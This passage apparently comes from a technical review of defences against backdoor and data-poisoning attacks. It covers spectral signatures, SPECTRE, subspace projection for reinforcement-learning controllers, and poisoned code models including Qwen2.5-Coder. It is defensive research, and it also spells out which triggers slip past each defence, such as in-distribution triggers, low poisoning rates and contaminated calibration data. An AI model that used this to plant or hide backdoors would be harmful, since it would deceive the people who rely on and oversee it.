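Detection was weakest where the network had learned the trigger least well. The run that left 57 poisoned images behind had the weakest backdoor, which worked on 74 per cent of triggered test images. When there were 250 poisoned images and the backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time, at most one poisoned image remained. This fits the formula, since a network that responds weakly to a trigger will tend to produce a smaller Δ.

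Tran and colleagues also widened the clean class by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets". When they poisoned it with car images containing the trigger, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. In a test on a VGG network with 500 poisoned images, the method left at most 23 of them.

### Whitening the clean data first

These results depended on having hundreds of poisoned images in a class. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with fewer poisoned images and other triggers. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed when allowed to remove 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned. For clustering, Hayase and colleagues specified which of the two clusters held more poison, which is the hardest part to determine.

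| Trigger | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| One of three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| One of three pixels | 250 | 0 | 35 | 241 |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Faint stripes | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |

When the original method fails to pick out the poisoned images, using it may be worse than doing nothing, because it still removes a set number of images and takes clean ones instead. With 125 poisoned images that had a one-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked on 63 per cent of triggered test images before the defence and 83 per cent after it. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may account for part of the rise.

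Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to the same problem as in the worked example. The trigger had shifted the activations in a direction in which clean images vary little, and directions in which clean images vary more ranked above it. They correct this by whitening the data, which rescales it so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction.

Suppose clean samples have a standard deviation of 1 in their widest direction and 0.1 along the shift, the shift is 3 units long, and ε is 1 per cent. The shift adds only 0.09 to the variance along its direction, so the widest direction, with a variance of 1, remains the top one. Whitening rescales the clean variance to 1 in every direction, which makes the shift 30 units long. The shift then adds 8.9 to the variance along its direction, which becomes the top one.

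Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only the contaminated mixture. Whitening with the covariance of that mixture would set the mixture's variance to 1 in every direction, including the trigger's, so no direction would stand out. *SPECTRE* therefore uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards the samples that most distort the estimate.

*SPECTRE* also changes the score, combining a sample's position along the top directions with its overall distance from the centre. A strong trigger can spread the triggered samples over many directions, and the top direction may then point well away from the shift (by 36 degrees in one case). Among 500 images with a one-pixel trigger, scoring along the top direction alone missed 118, and the combined score missed none. Among 62 images that each carried one of three one-pixel triggers, overall distance alone missed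 22, and the combined score missed five.

Both the whitening and the robust estimate matter. Of 250 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues removed 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening.

The number of samples needed to guarantee an accurate robust estimate grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions. The image network had 4,096 activations and only about 5,000 images per class, so *SPECTRE* first reduces the activations to their top k singular directions. Too small a k may leave out the trigger's direction, while too large a k includes directions in which clean samples have many extreme values, which distort the estimate. No single k worked in every experiment, so the algorithm tries many and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

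Whitening cannot separate groups that overlap, because a shift of half a clean standard deviation is still half a standard deviation afterwards. Hayase and colleagues tested *SPECTRE* on nine other pairs of classes, using 125 poisoned images that each carried one of three pixels. For three of the pairs, it removed at most one poisoned image. They suspect that the network had merged the clean and triggered representations in an earlier layer, leaving little difference to amplify in the layer they examined.

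### Several directions and other layers

A simpler remedy is to keep the original data and score each sample on the top k singular vectors together. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) proposed this in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* for networks that read a piece of program code and predict its name. Their triggers were lines of code that never run. These triggers change the input in more complex ways than a single-pixel trigger does, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected the trace to spread over several directions. They chose k = 10, although raising k did not always help.

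The covariance formula suggests a second reason for using more directions. Suppose the three largest clean variances are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and a trigger shifts the activations by 6 units in another direction, where clean samples hardly vary. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the shift adds a variance of 0.36, which is the third largest. The original method misses it, but a score on three directions includes it. At 10 per cent, the shift adds 3.2, which is the largest, and further directions only add clean variation to the scores.

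*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of k on models that summarise Python code, comparing seven values from 1 to 50 with three kinds of trigger. Before the defence, every backdoor worked on all triggered test samples. The table shows the average success rate after the defence.

| Poisoning rate | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
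|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At the 1 per cent rate, the method almost always failed with fewer directions but often succeeded with more. At the higher rates, a small k did slightly better, as the formula predicts, but the differences are well within the margins of error.

Heavy poisoning also looks harder to detect than light poisoning in the table, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. Much of this is probably because Le and colleagues always removed 10 or 15 per cent of the data. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, this is at least ten times the number of poisoned samples. At a rate of 10 per cent, removing 10 per cent of the data catches every poisoned sample only if no clean sample is removed.

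Most later studies of code models had copied the setting k = 10 with a removal share of 1.5ε. Le and colleagues found a better setting in six of nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. With randomly varying triggers and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the best setting cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 4.3 per cent. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, even the best setting left the success rate at 99 per cent. They identified the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the backdoor's success rate, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger.

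They also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code, at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the backdoor's success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 100 to 50 per cent and from 25 to 12.5 per cent. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent for a trigger that was the same in every sample.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the number of directions, and the best layer can differ between networks. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared the output of the encoder, which turns the code into vectors, with the context vectors, which the next stage computes by giving more weight to the relevant parts. In a network called code2seq, with 5 per cent poisoning and a fixed trigger, the method detected 17.6 per cent of the poisoned samples from the encoder output and 96.9 per cent from the context vectors. They point out that this encoder's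 output is less informative because it is a plain average over many parts of the program. In a different network, with 1 per cent poisoning, the method detected 99.6 per cent from the encoder output and none from the context vectors.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

All these versions use ε to set how much data to remove, but a real defender does not know ε. *SPECTRE* needs it twice, for the robust estimate and for the final removal.

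If the defender underestimates the poisoning rate, the method leaves poisoned samples in the data, however well it ranks them. For example, if the defender assumes 1 per cent and the true rate is 10 per cent, the method removes 1.5 per cent of the data and at least 85 per cent of the poisoned samples remain. The method discards clean data unnecessarily when the estimate is too high. If the defender assumes 10 per cent and the true rate is 1 per cent, at least 14 of every 15 removed samples are clean. The method removes its full quota even if the dataset contains no poison.

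Moderate errors may do little harm when the ranking is good. In three tests by Hayase and colleagues, *SPECTRE* removed about the same share of the poison whether it removed 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 times as many samples as the attacker had planted. Those tests varied only the number of samples removed, not the value of ε in the robust estimate.

The defender also cannot judge success by the share of poison removed, because a small remainder may be enough to keep the backdoor working. Le and colleagues found that this share was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The purity of the remaining data was more strongly related, at 0.76. In one of their tests with a fixed trigger, only 0.17 per cent of the remaining samples were poisoned, and the backdoor still worked 28 per cent of the time. Calculating either measure requires knowing which samples are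 poisoned, so both are more useful to researchers comparing methods than to a defender who has only the suspect data.

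## How does subspace projection work, and which triggers does it miss?

Subspace projection needs only clean rollouts, so it suits someone who has downloaded a finished controller. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed it for users who cannot retrain a policy but can test it somewhere safe, as a car owner might test a driving policy on an enclosed track for a few days. The method filters the sensor readings to keep the trigger from reaching the network, without looking for the backdoor itself.

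### Filtering the observations

The user runs the suspect policy in the trusted environment for n episodes and takes one state from each, which keeps the samples independent. After subtracting the mean state μ, the user computes the singular vectors of the samples, which are the directions of greatest variation that spectral signatures also uses. The top d of these become the columns of a matrix U, and the safe subspace consists of all their combinations. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects a vector onto this subspace, and the policy then acts on

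ŝ = μ + P(s − μ)

instead of on s. If a trigger adds a vector Δ to the state, the projected part becomes

P(s + Δ − μ) = P(s − μ) + PΔ

When Δ is at right angles to the safe subspace, PΔ is zero, and the policy receives the same input as it would without the trigger. Any part of Δ that lies inside the subspace passes through unchanged.

The stirred-tank reactor shows how subspace projection can work even when each of a trigger's values looks ordinary. Leaving aside the target concentration, if concentration and temperature are measured in standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of −0.9, clean states lie close to a falling line, with a variance of 1.9 along it and 0.1 across it. A trigger with both readings 2 standard deviations above their means lies 2.83 units from the line, about nine times the clean states' standard deviation of 0.32 in that direction.

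Whether the method catches this trigger depends on d. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰. On the reactor, this rule would keep both directions, so the subspace would be the whole plane and the filter would do nothing. A rule that cuts at the largest drop between successive singular values would keep only the line. Bharti and colleagues found that performance fell when d was too small, which removes information the policy needs, and also when d was too large, which lets triggers through.

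### The performance guarantee

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the filtered policy can lose. Let V* be the total reward that the best policy expects in the clean environment, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. Let V be the total that the filtered policy expects while an attacker uses the trigger at will. Then, with high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + e

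The terms are as follows:

- D is the number of sensor inputs, and λ_{d+1} to λ_D are the clean variances in the directions that the filter discards. The square root is therefore the typical length of what it removes from a clean state.
- L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as its input changes.
- 1/(1 − γ)² allows for the way small errors add up over time. It equals 10,000 when γ is 0.99.
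- e is the error from estimating the subspace with a limited number of samples.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. Projecting clean states onto the true safe subspace adds at most the first term to the loss. The trigger then adds nothing, because the projection removes it. Using the estimated subspace instead of the true one adds at most e.

The number of samples required is

n ≥ C·d·B²L²K⁴‖Σ‖² × (D + log(2/p)) / (g²(1 − γ)⁴e²)

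where C is a constant, B limits the average length of a triggered state, K describes how often clean states take extreme values, ‖Σ‖ is the largest clean variance and p is the permitted chance of failure. The gap g is the difference between the smallest variance kept and the largest one discarded. With a small gap, sampling noise can easily swap a safe direction for a discarded one.

The theorem assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and the backdoored policy is optimal when no trigger is present. It also covers only policies that choose from a finite set of actions. Extending it to a continuous action, such as setting the reactor's cooling-water temperature, would need a further assumption about how much a small error in the action can reduce the reward.

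Even where it applies, the guarantee is often too loose to be useful. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100 in total. The bound's first term falls below 100 only if L times the square root is less than 0.01, so clean operation must produce almost no variation along the discarded directions. The sample requirement is also very pessimistic. With 32 inputs, γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the factor D/((1 − γ)⁴e²) alone is 3.2 billion.

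### The Atari tests

In practice far fewer samples were enough. Bharti and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy receives 32 numbers from the game's memory, eight from each of the last four time steps. The trigger set one unused byte, always 0 in normal play, to 255. The filtered policy regained its full clean performance with no more than 24 samples. This trigger is about as easy to remove as a trigger can be, because the clean variance in its direction is exactly zero.

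In Breakout, the input is four 84 × 84 images, or 28,224 numbers. The trigger was a 6 × 6 square in a corner. The safe subspace had about 20,000 dimensions. Estimating that many directions takes at least as many samples, and one test used 32,768. The filtered policy again recovered.

A later test with similar patches went worse. *BehaviorGuard* reports the following average game scores:

| Game | Clean, no filter | Clean, filtered | Triggered, no filter | Triggered, filtered |
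|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

The filter removed much of the trigger's effect, but it also lowered the policy's score in clean play by about half or more. This drop may be due to too little calibration data. For its timing comparison, *BehaviorGuard* calibrated the method on ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, which gives at most 20,000 highly correlated states. If the scores come from the same calibration, the estimated subspace for Breakout was probably too small.

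Projection was also slow on images. In *BehaviorGuard*'s timings, 1,000 episodes took about 77 minutes with the filter and about 14 minutes without it, and the filter first needed nearly an hour of preparation. Preparation time grows with D³ and the time per step with D², so neither would matter for a controller with three inputs.

### The residual as a detector

The part of a state that the filter throws away can also serve as an alarm. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, use its length, the residual

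ρ(s) = ‖(I − P)(s − μ)‖

and raise an alarm when ρ exceeds the value that 99 per cent of the calibration states stay below. About 1 per cent of clean states will therefore cause false alarms. On the reactor, which acts 3,456 times a day, this would mean about 35 false alarms a day.

Suppose clean states are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in every discarded direction, and the trigger adds a fixed shift. With this threshold, for half of the triggered states to raise an alarm, the part of the shift outside the subspace must be about 2.6σ long if the filter discards one direction, 3.8σ for ten, and 6.5σ for 140. Each discarded direction adds noise to the residual, so the shift has to be larger to stand out.

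Unlike the calculation for spectral signatures, this one does not include the poisoning rate, because the clean rollouts provide the reference. It also uses the spread in the discarded directions as σ, which is usually much smaller than the spread in the widest direction.

### A telecom controller with 160 inputs

Uddin and colleagues tested both the filter and the alarm on a controller for a mobile phone network. It receives eight measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength, from each of the last 20 time steps, so D = 160. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it. They estimated a 20-dimensional safe subspace from 2,048 clean states and planted backdoors with four published attacks (TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept).

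In the main experiment, the filter recovered 100 per cent of the return lost to each attack, and the residual detected triggered states with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. The recovery follows largely from how Uddin and colleagues built the triggers. They started with a change that made the telemetry look worse, with lower data rates and more errors, and then deleted the part inside the safe subspace. The filter removes everything outside that subspace, so it removed the whole trigger. The experiment did test whether the policy worked on filtered readings and whether the triggers were large enough to stand out from the clean residual, but not whether a real trigger would lie outside the subspace.

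A second experiment left the change to the telemetry intact, so the trigger altered the same measurements the way they vary in the policy's normal inputs. The table shows how much of the trigger's length lay outside the subspace and how much of the lost return two filters recovered. The autoencoder is a neural network trained on clean data to compress each input to 24 numbers and rebuild it.

| Attack | Trigger's length outside the subspace | Recovered by projection | Recovered by autoencoder |
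|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For the last three attacks, the residual's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, close to chance. For TrojDRL, the average residual was lower for triggered states than for clean ones. The change to the telemetry depended on the state, so it could cancel part of the variation already outside the subspace. A fixed shift would instead raise the average squared residual, because clean deviations average out to zero.

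Uddin and colleagues call the outside share the "sole predictor of recovery". Recovery does rise with it, but the evidence comes from only four attacks. Recovery also depends on whether what remains of the trigger can still activate the backdoor, which could differ between two policies with the same outside share.

The telemetry still contained the information needed to detect these triggers. A small neural network separated clean from triggered windows with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks. It used features designed by Uddin and colleagues, including ratios between measurements and checks that the measurements were physically consistent. It also learned from labelled clean and triggered examples, which a defender who does not know the trigger would not have. The autoencoder is a fairer comparison because it trained only on clean data.

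### An easy measure of recovery

All the recovery figures for this controller come from a very simple task. The reward penalises the harmful action and never favours it, so maintaining service is always the right choice in clean operation. A defence that ignored the telemetry and always maintained service would get a perfect defence score and presumably recover the full return. Full recovery therefore does not show that the filter preserved the details a more demanding controller would need.

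Two other results suggest that the controller needed little of its input. Recovery stayed at 100 per cent when Uddin and colleagues cut the calibration set to eight samples, and when they used a subspace that had almost no overlap with the original, at an average angle of 79 degrees to it. They call the samples states in one place and episodes in another. If they were states, eight of them would span at most seven directions after centring, too few for the intended 20-dimensional subspace.

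The theoretical guarantee is nearly uninformative for this controller. Even with 80 dimensions, the discarded clean variance was 0.69. With the controller's γ of 0.99, this makes the first term of the guarantee about 8,300 times L, while the maximum possible loss is 100.

### Calibration data that contains triggers

The subspace at 79 degrees came from a test of contaminated calibration, in which 10 per cent of the 2,048 states contained triggers. Triggers outside the original subspace remained harmless. With the full change to the telemetry, the results were mixed:

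| Attack | Recovery, clean calibration | Recovery, contaminated calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| SleeperNets | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Q-Incept | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| TrojDRL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Recovery is poor for SleeperNets, but the paper's tables give different figures for it. This table gives 7.5 per cent with clean calibration, while two others give 22.1 per cent for what appears to be the same test.

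BadRL went from almost full recovery to none. Uddin and colleagues explain that the contaminated subspace had absorbed the trigger's directions, which is the same effect that makes spectral signatures work. A trigger with shift Δ in a share ε of the calibration states again adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². If clean states hardly vary in its direction, it enters the safe subspace when

|Δ| > √(λ_d / (ε(1 − ε)))

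where λ_d is the smallest clean variance that the subspace keeps. With 10 per cent contamination, 3.3 times the corresponding standard deviation is enough. Spectral signatures needs the trigger to exceed the largest clean variance, but here it has to exceed only the d-th largest, so contamination can spoil a safe subspace while the trigger is still too weak for spectral signatures to find. Nothing in this calculation explains why contamination improved recovery from Q-Incept.

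### Triggers made of ordinary values

In-distribution triggers are harder to filter out. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) returned to Breakout, using a missing tile in the wall as the trigger. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, but the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible.

Projection neutralised a plain white square in the corner, as it had for Bharti and colleagues, but it did not restore the policy's performance when the trigger was the missing tile. Vyas and colleagues varied the number of clean samples and the dimension of the subspace, up to 28,000, and saw at most a slight improvement above 25,000 dimensions. They conclude that the trigger lay within the safe subspace. The test covers one trigger in one game, but projection would leave any trigger within the safe subspace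 intact.

A linear subspace contains every combination of its directions, including combinations that never occur in practice. Suppose two sensor readings are each usually 0 and sometimes 2, but never both 2. The clean states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) vary in both directions, so the safe subspace is the whole plane and the trigger (2, 2) has a residual of zero. The reactor trigger was detectable only because the relationship between concentration and temperature was close to linear.

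Filtering causes another problem when the trigger is a real condition. In the model that Bharti and colleagues use, the trigger changes what the policy perceives but not the true state, so removing it restores the correct observation. In the reactor, the tank really is hot and contains a lot of A. Projecting this state onto the falling line puts it exactly at the average, so the policy would cool the tank as if its state were normal. The filter would block the harmful setting of 302 kelvin, but it would also hide the overheating from the policy. Raising an alarm and handing control to an operator would be safer.

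*PolicyGuard* similarly classes the method as a defence against triggers that an attacker adds to the observation, but not against those that arise from another agent's behaviour.

### Projecting the activations instead

Bharti, Uddin and Vyas and their colleagues all applied projection to observations. The same calculation could also run on the penultimate layer. Let h(s) be its activations for state s, and let m be their mean over clean rollouts. The defender computes the singular vectors of the centred clean activations and puts the top k in a matrix V. The residual becomes

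r(s) = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(h(s) − m)‖

and the filtered action is

â = w·(m + VVᵀ(h(s) − m)) + c

where w and c are the output layer's weights and offset, as before.

The main reason to project hidden activations instead of observations is that hidden neurons are nonlinear. A policy with a backdoor for the state (2, 2) has to distinguish it from (2, 0) and (0, 2) somewhere in the network. A neuron could do this by computing tanh(5(x₁ + x₂ − 3)) from the two readings x₁ and x₂, which is almost exactly −1 for all three clean states and +1 for the trigger. Clean rollouts would show almost no variation along this neuron's axis, so the jump of 2 would stand out in r(s), even though the observation's residual is zero.

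The filter's effect on clean behavior is also easier to measure. The output layer is a weighted sum, so filtering changes the action by at most ‖w‖ × r(s), the length of the weight vector times the residual. If ‖w‖ is 2 and the residual stays below 0.05 on clean states, the action changes by no more than 0.1. The defender can check this on clean rollouts without estimating L.

However, an attacker who trains the network also shapes its activations. The argument above requires a trace of the trigger to reach the penultimate layer in a direction that clean activations do not use. If the earlier layers map the overheated tank and a cold tank to the same activations, r(s) is equally small for both. Even if one part of the trigger's shift in activations is detected, the filter may keep the part that produces 302 kelvin. A trigger can change the action only by shifting the activations along w,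 and clean activations usually vary along w too, because the policy uses many actions in normal operation.

Projecting activations also requires access to the hidden layers. Uddin and colleagues chose to project observations, which doesn't require that access, partly because network operators may receive their controllers as sealed software.

There appears to be no published test of linear projection on a control policy's penultimate activations. The closest published method is *TMT*, which trains nonlinear models of clean internal representations in large robot policies. On tasks absent from its training data, it detected 100, 83.4 and 73.6 per cent of triggered runs for three attacks, and wrongly flagged 0.6, 8.6 and 0 per cent of clean runs, respectively. These policies process long sequences of image and text tokens, so the results may not hold for a network with 64 neurons per layer.

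Work outside control policies has also filtered hidden features. *Subspace Defense* (2024) projects a classifier's features onto the leading principal components of clean features, which is the same operation as VVᵀ. It defends against adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes that fool a network without a planted backdoor. Projection reduced their effect but did not eliminate it. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) inserts a trained layer that suppresses backdoor features in a classifier. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) learns to divide the feature space into clean and adversarial subspaces, for models made by merging several others.

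## What replaces class labels when the output is a continuous action?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on class labels to group samples, which keeps the large differences between classes out of the comparison and makes poisoned samples a larger share of the group they fall in. Continuous outputs such as a valve position or a cooling-water temperature can't serve as labels, because nearly every sample has its own value and most classes would have a single member.

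Chen and colleagues attributed part of their success to the fact that a classifier never has to learn the differences within a class. The defender of a controller loses this advantage too. Two states that need slightly different valve positions also need different activations, so the controller has to learn the differences between them.

### Four ways to group the samples

The simplest substitute is to treat the whole log as one class. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) did this with policies for three simulated robots and a simulated car. It reduced the penultimate-layer activations to three principal components, ran k-means with two clusters, and flagged any cluster that held less than 35 per cent of the samples. Using a single class keeps the triggered samples together and requires no decision about where to divide the data. However, it doesn't remove any of the variation that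 comes from the action or raise the share of triggered samples.

Pooling can also mix activations that are not comparable. *TrojanTO* (2025) applied the same procedure to a transformer that reads states, actions and desired returns as separate inputs, and detected nothing. The paper attributes this to activations differing far more between the three types of input than between clean and triggered states. This is plausible, though the accompanying plot shows only clean runs. An obvious remedy would be to sort the activations by input type first.

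Ranking a pooled dataset can still be useful. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applied spectral signatures to code-completion models. Discarding the top 2 per cent of the training data removed more than half of the poisoned samples for every attack but one, although there was no clear gap between the scores of clean and poisoned samples. For the remaining attack, the defender had to discard 60 per cent of the data to remove 80 per cent of the poisoned samples.

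A second option is to split the samples by the sign of the action. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) did this by separating acceleration from deceleration. The split removes one large difference within each group, and if the attacker's target lies on one side, it roughly doubles the share of triggered samples in that group. But gentle and violent corrections stay in the same group, and some actions, such as a temperature between 295 and 302 kelvin, have no meaningful sign.

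Cutting the action range into bins comes closest to restoring classes. If 10,000 clean samples are divided equally among 20 bins, 100 triggered samples with the same action would make up about 17 per cent of their bin. But if the target action is a fully open valve, and the valve is also fully open in 3,000 clean samples, the same 100 would make up only 3 per cent. The action varies less within narrower bins, but 200 bins would hold only 50 samples each, too few to measure the variation of 64 neurons in every direction. The shortage of samples is much worse when the action has several components. Five bins for each of the six joint torques of a simulated robot would give 15,625 combinations, more than there are samples.

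The last option is to regress the activations on the action and examine what is left. For neuron j, a straight-line fit leaves the remainder

rⱼ = hⱼ − h̄ⱼ − βⱼ(a − ā), where βⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, a)/Var(a)

and the bars mark averages over the log. All the samples stay in one group, and the method extends easily to several action components. If a trigger shifts the activations by Δ and the action by δ, it shifts the remainder by Δ − βδ, so the fit discards any part of the trace that resembles an ordinary change of action. A straight line also fits poorly where a neuron's response flattens out, and this leaves a curved pattern that has nothing to do with a trigger. A more flexible fit would remove the curve, but it could also bend towards a dense group of triggered samples and hide them.

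The k-means threshold allows a rough comparison of the four rules. Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples are triggered, and the clean activations have a standard deviation of 3 in their widest direction. Suppose also that activations along this direction have a correlation of 0.95 with the action, so their standard deviation falls to 0.94 once the action is held fixed. Assume that the clean standard deviation is at most 0.94 in every other direction, and that the trigger's shift is unrelated to the action. The table gives the smallest shift that k-means would isolate.

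| Grouping rule | Triggered share, one target action | Smallest shift | Triggered share, actions spread out | Smallest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 1% | 24 | 1% | 24 |
| Split by sign | 2% | 11 | 1% | 16 |
| 20 bins | 17% | 2.0 | 1% | 7.5 |
| Regression | 1% | 7.5 | 1% | 7.5 |

Bins are much the best rule when the attacker has one target action. Gong and Wang and their colleagues tried neither bins nor regression.

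### Backdoors with no single target

The right-hand columns of the table describe an untargeted backdoor, which causes a different bad action in each state. *TrojDRL* planted one in an agent for the game Crazy Climber with 80,000 triggered states, about 8,900 for each action. The backdoor that Gong and colleagues studied makes the policy behave like one trained to fail, so the harmful action depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

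In the 20-bin example, such a backdoor leaves about five triggered samples among the 500 in each bin. That brings the share back to 1 per cent, and a cluster of five is hard to recognise. The triggered samples may not even shift in the same way, because they have to produce different actions. Regression is then the better choice, because it keeps all 100 triggered samples together and removes the differences that their actions explain. It still works only if the network represents the trigger similarly across states.

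*Don't Watch Me* (2022) describes a related problem in a driving policy with discrete actions. Its test set contained 24,000 samples, 494 of them triggered, divided into five groups by type of action. Clustering and spectral signatures both failed, which the paper attributes partly to the small number of triggered samples and partly to the lack of a one-to-one link between poisoned samples and malicious outputs like the one in image classification.

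### Defences built for regression networks

Two published defences for regression networks, which output numbers instead of classes, avoid the grouping problem altogether.

*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that estimate gaze direction or head position from an image. Many classifier defences test each class as the attacker's possible target, but a continuous output has infinitely many possible targets. In a classifier, a few strongly activated neurons can also determine the predicted class, whereas every neuron contributes to a continuous output.

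Their method, DRMGuard, searches for a small change to the images that makes the network give nearly the same output for all of them. The search does not fix that output in advance. It favours changes that bring the activations to nearly the same angle to the output weights. If a small enough change works, DRMGuard reports a backdoor. For each of four attacks, Du and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored gaze networks, and DRMGuard classified 95 per cent correctly. With one attack on four different datasets, its accuracy ranged from 70 to 100 per cent.

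Du and colleagues also adapted four classifier defences. Two of these search for triggers, and in the adapted versions the search also chooses the target output. They reached AUROCs of 0.38 and 0.60 across the four attacks, against 1.00 for DRMGuard. The other two try to repair the network by removing or suppressing neurons. One raised the average error on triggered images from 15.9 to 16.8 and the other lowered it to 13.1, while DRMGuard's repair lowered it to 3.3.

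DRMGuard assumes that all triggered inputs lead to one output, so it would miss an untargeted backdoor. It might also raise false alarms on controllers, because a small change to one sensor reading can correctly make a clean controller open a valve fully from many different states.

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) studied a network that estimates the price of a financial option from five numbers, an input size much closer to a controller's. Their defence uses an oracle, a slower calculation that gives the correct price, to find points where the network's error is locally largest. It then checks how many training samples lie near each point. A large error close to many samples is suspicious, because large errors are normally expected where data is sparse.

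The training set contained 200,000 correct samples, 2,000 with inflated prices, and 8,000 correct ones that the attacker had placed around the inflated ones. The search found 15,847 error peaks. Only six had more than 500 training samples nearby, and all six lay in or near the backdoor's region. Deleting the samples around those six would remove 1,823 of the 2,000 inflated samples and only 24 of the 200,000 ordinary ones.

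A controller's oracle could be an optimiser that calculates each action from a model of the plant but is too slow for live use. Li and colleagues point out that a defender with an oracle can also check every training sample directly, though this takes more computation. Neither check needs the network's activations.

### Clusters in normal operation

Grouping by action leaves another source of variation, because a plant operates in a few distinct regimes. During start-up, the readings are far from their targets and many neurons are near the ends of their range. In steady state, the readings barely change, so the activations form a dense cluster. In saturation, a valve or heater has reached its limit, so many different states produce the same action. Plants often switch between regimes quickly, which leaves few samples in between. The sizes of the resulting clusters depend on the operating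 schedule. For example, a plant that restarts every day has a larger start-up cluster than one that runs for months.

*TrojDRL* found separate clusters of activations in the game Breakout, even among samples with the same action. On clean inputs, the trojaned policy appeared to choose the attacker's target action for two different reasons. When 10 per cent of the samples were triggered, k-means with k = 2 put them in the same cluster as one of the clean groups. With k = 3 they formed their own cluster, but the experimenters could identify it only because they knew which samples were triggered.

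Raising the number of clusters, k, is not enough to give a defender a usable test. The smallest of three clusters can hold at most a third of the data, so a rule that flags any cluster with less than 35 per cent of the data would always raise an alarm. Varied clean data can also cause false alarms with two clusters. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the same rule would have flagged an entire class of unpoisoned malware samples.

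### A tank-level controller

A hypothetical controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level by filling or draining it. In 100 of the 10,000 samples in its log, a trigger makes it fill a tank that is already nearly full. Filling and draining produce two tight groups of activations, a distance D apart, and the triggered samples lie within the filling group or fairly close to it. The defender pools all the samples, runs k-means with two clusters and applies the 35 per cent rule.

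If filling and draining split the data 60/40, separating them lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by 0.6 × 0.4 × D², or 0.24D², where D is the distance between their means. Isolating the triggered samples, which are 1 per cent of the data, lowers it by only 0.0099Δ², where Δ is their distance from the clean mean. k-means would therefore isolate them only if Δ were more than 4.9 times D. Otherwise the smaller cluster is the draining one, with 40 per cent of the samples, and the rule does not flag it.

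If the split is 75/25, the triggered samples would still have to be 4.4 times D away, but the draining cluster now falls below the limit and the rule raises a false alarm. Acting on it, a defender would delete 2,500 clean samples, including all the training data on draining, and keep all 100 triggered ones. If filling makes up the 25 per cent instead, the flagged cluster contains every triggered sample, but 96 per cent of it is clean, and the rule would have raised the same alarm without any trigger.

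Spectral signatures would also fail when draining is the smaller group. The direction of greatest variation separates filling from draining, and the smaller group lies further from the overall mean, so the method would use its quota of 150 removals on clean draining samples.

Splitting by sign removes this difference, and the triggered samples then make up 1.7 per cent of the filling group in the 60/40 case. Within that group, k-means could separate full-flow filling after a start-up from small top-ups during steady running.

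### Samples that repeat each other

Photographs in a training set are usually separate examples, but a tank's level now is close to its level a second ago. If the correlation between samples falls by a factor ρ with each step, n samples determine an average only as precisely as

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 10,000 samples are worth about 526. With ρ = 0.98, they are worth about 101. The 100 triggered samples might likewise come from ten occasions of ten steps each, which gives the defender ten events to learn from.

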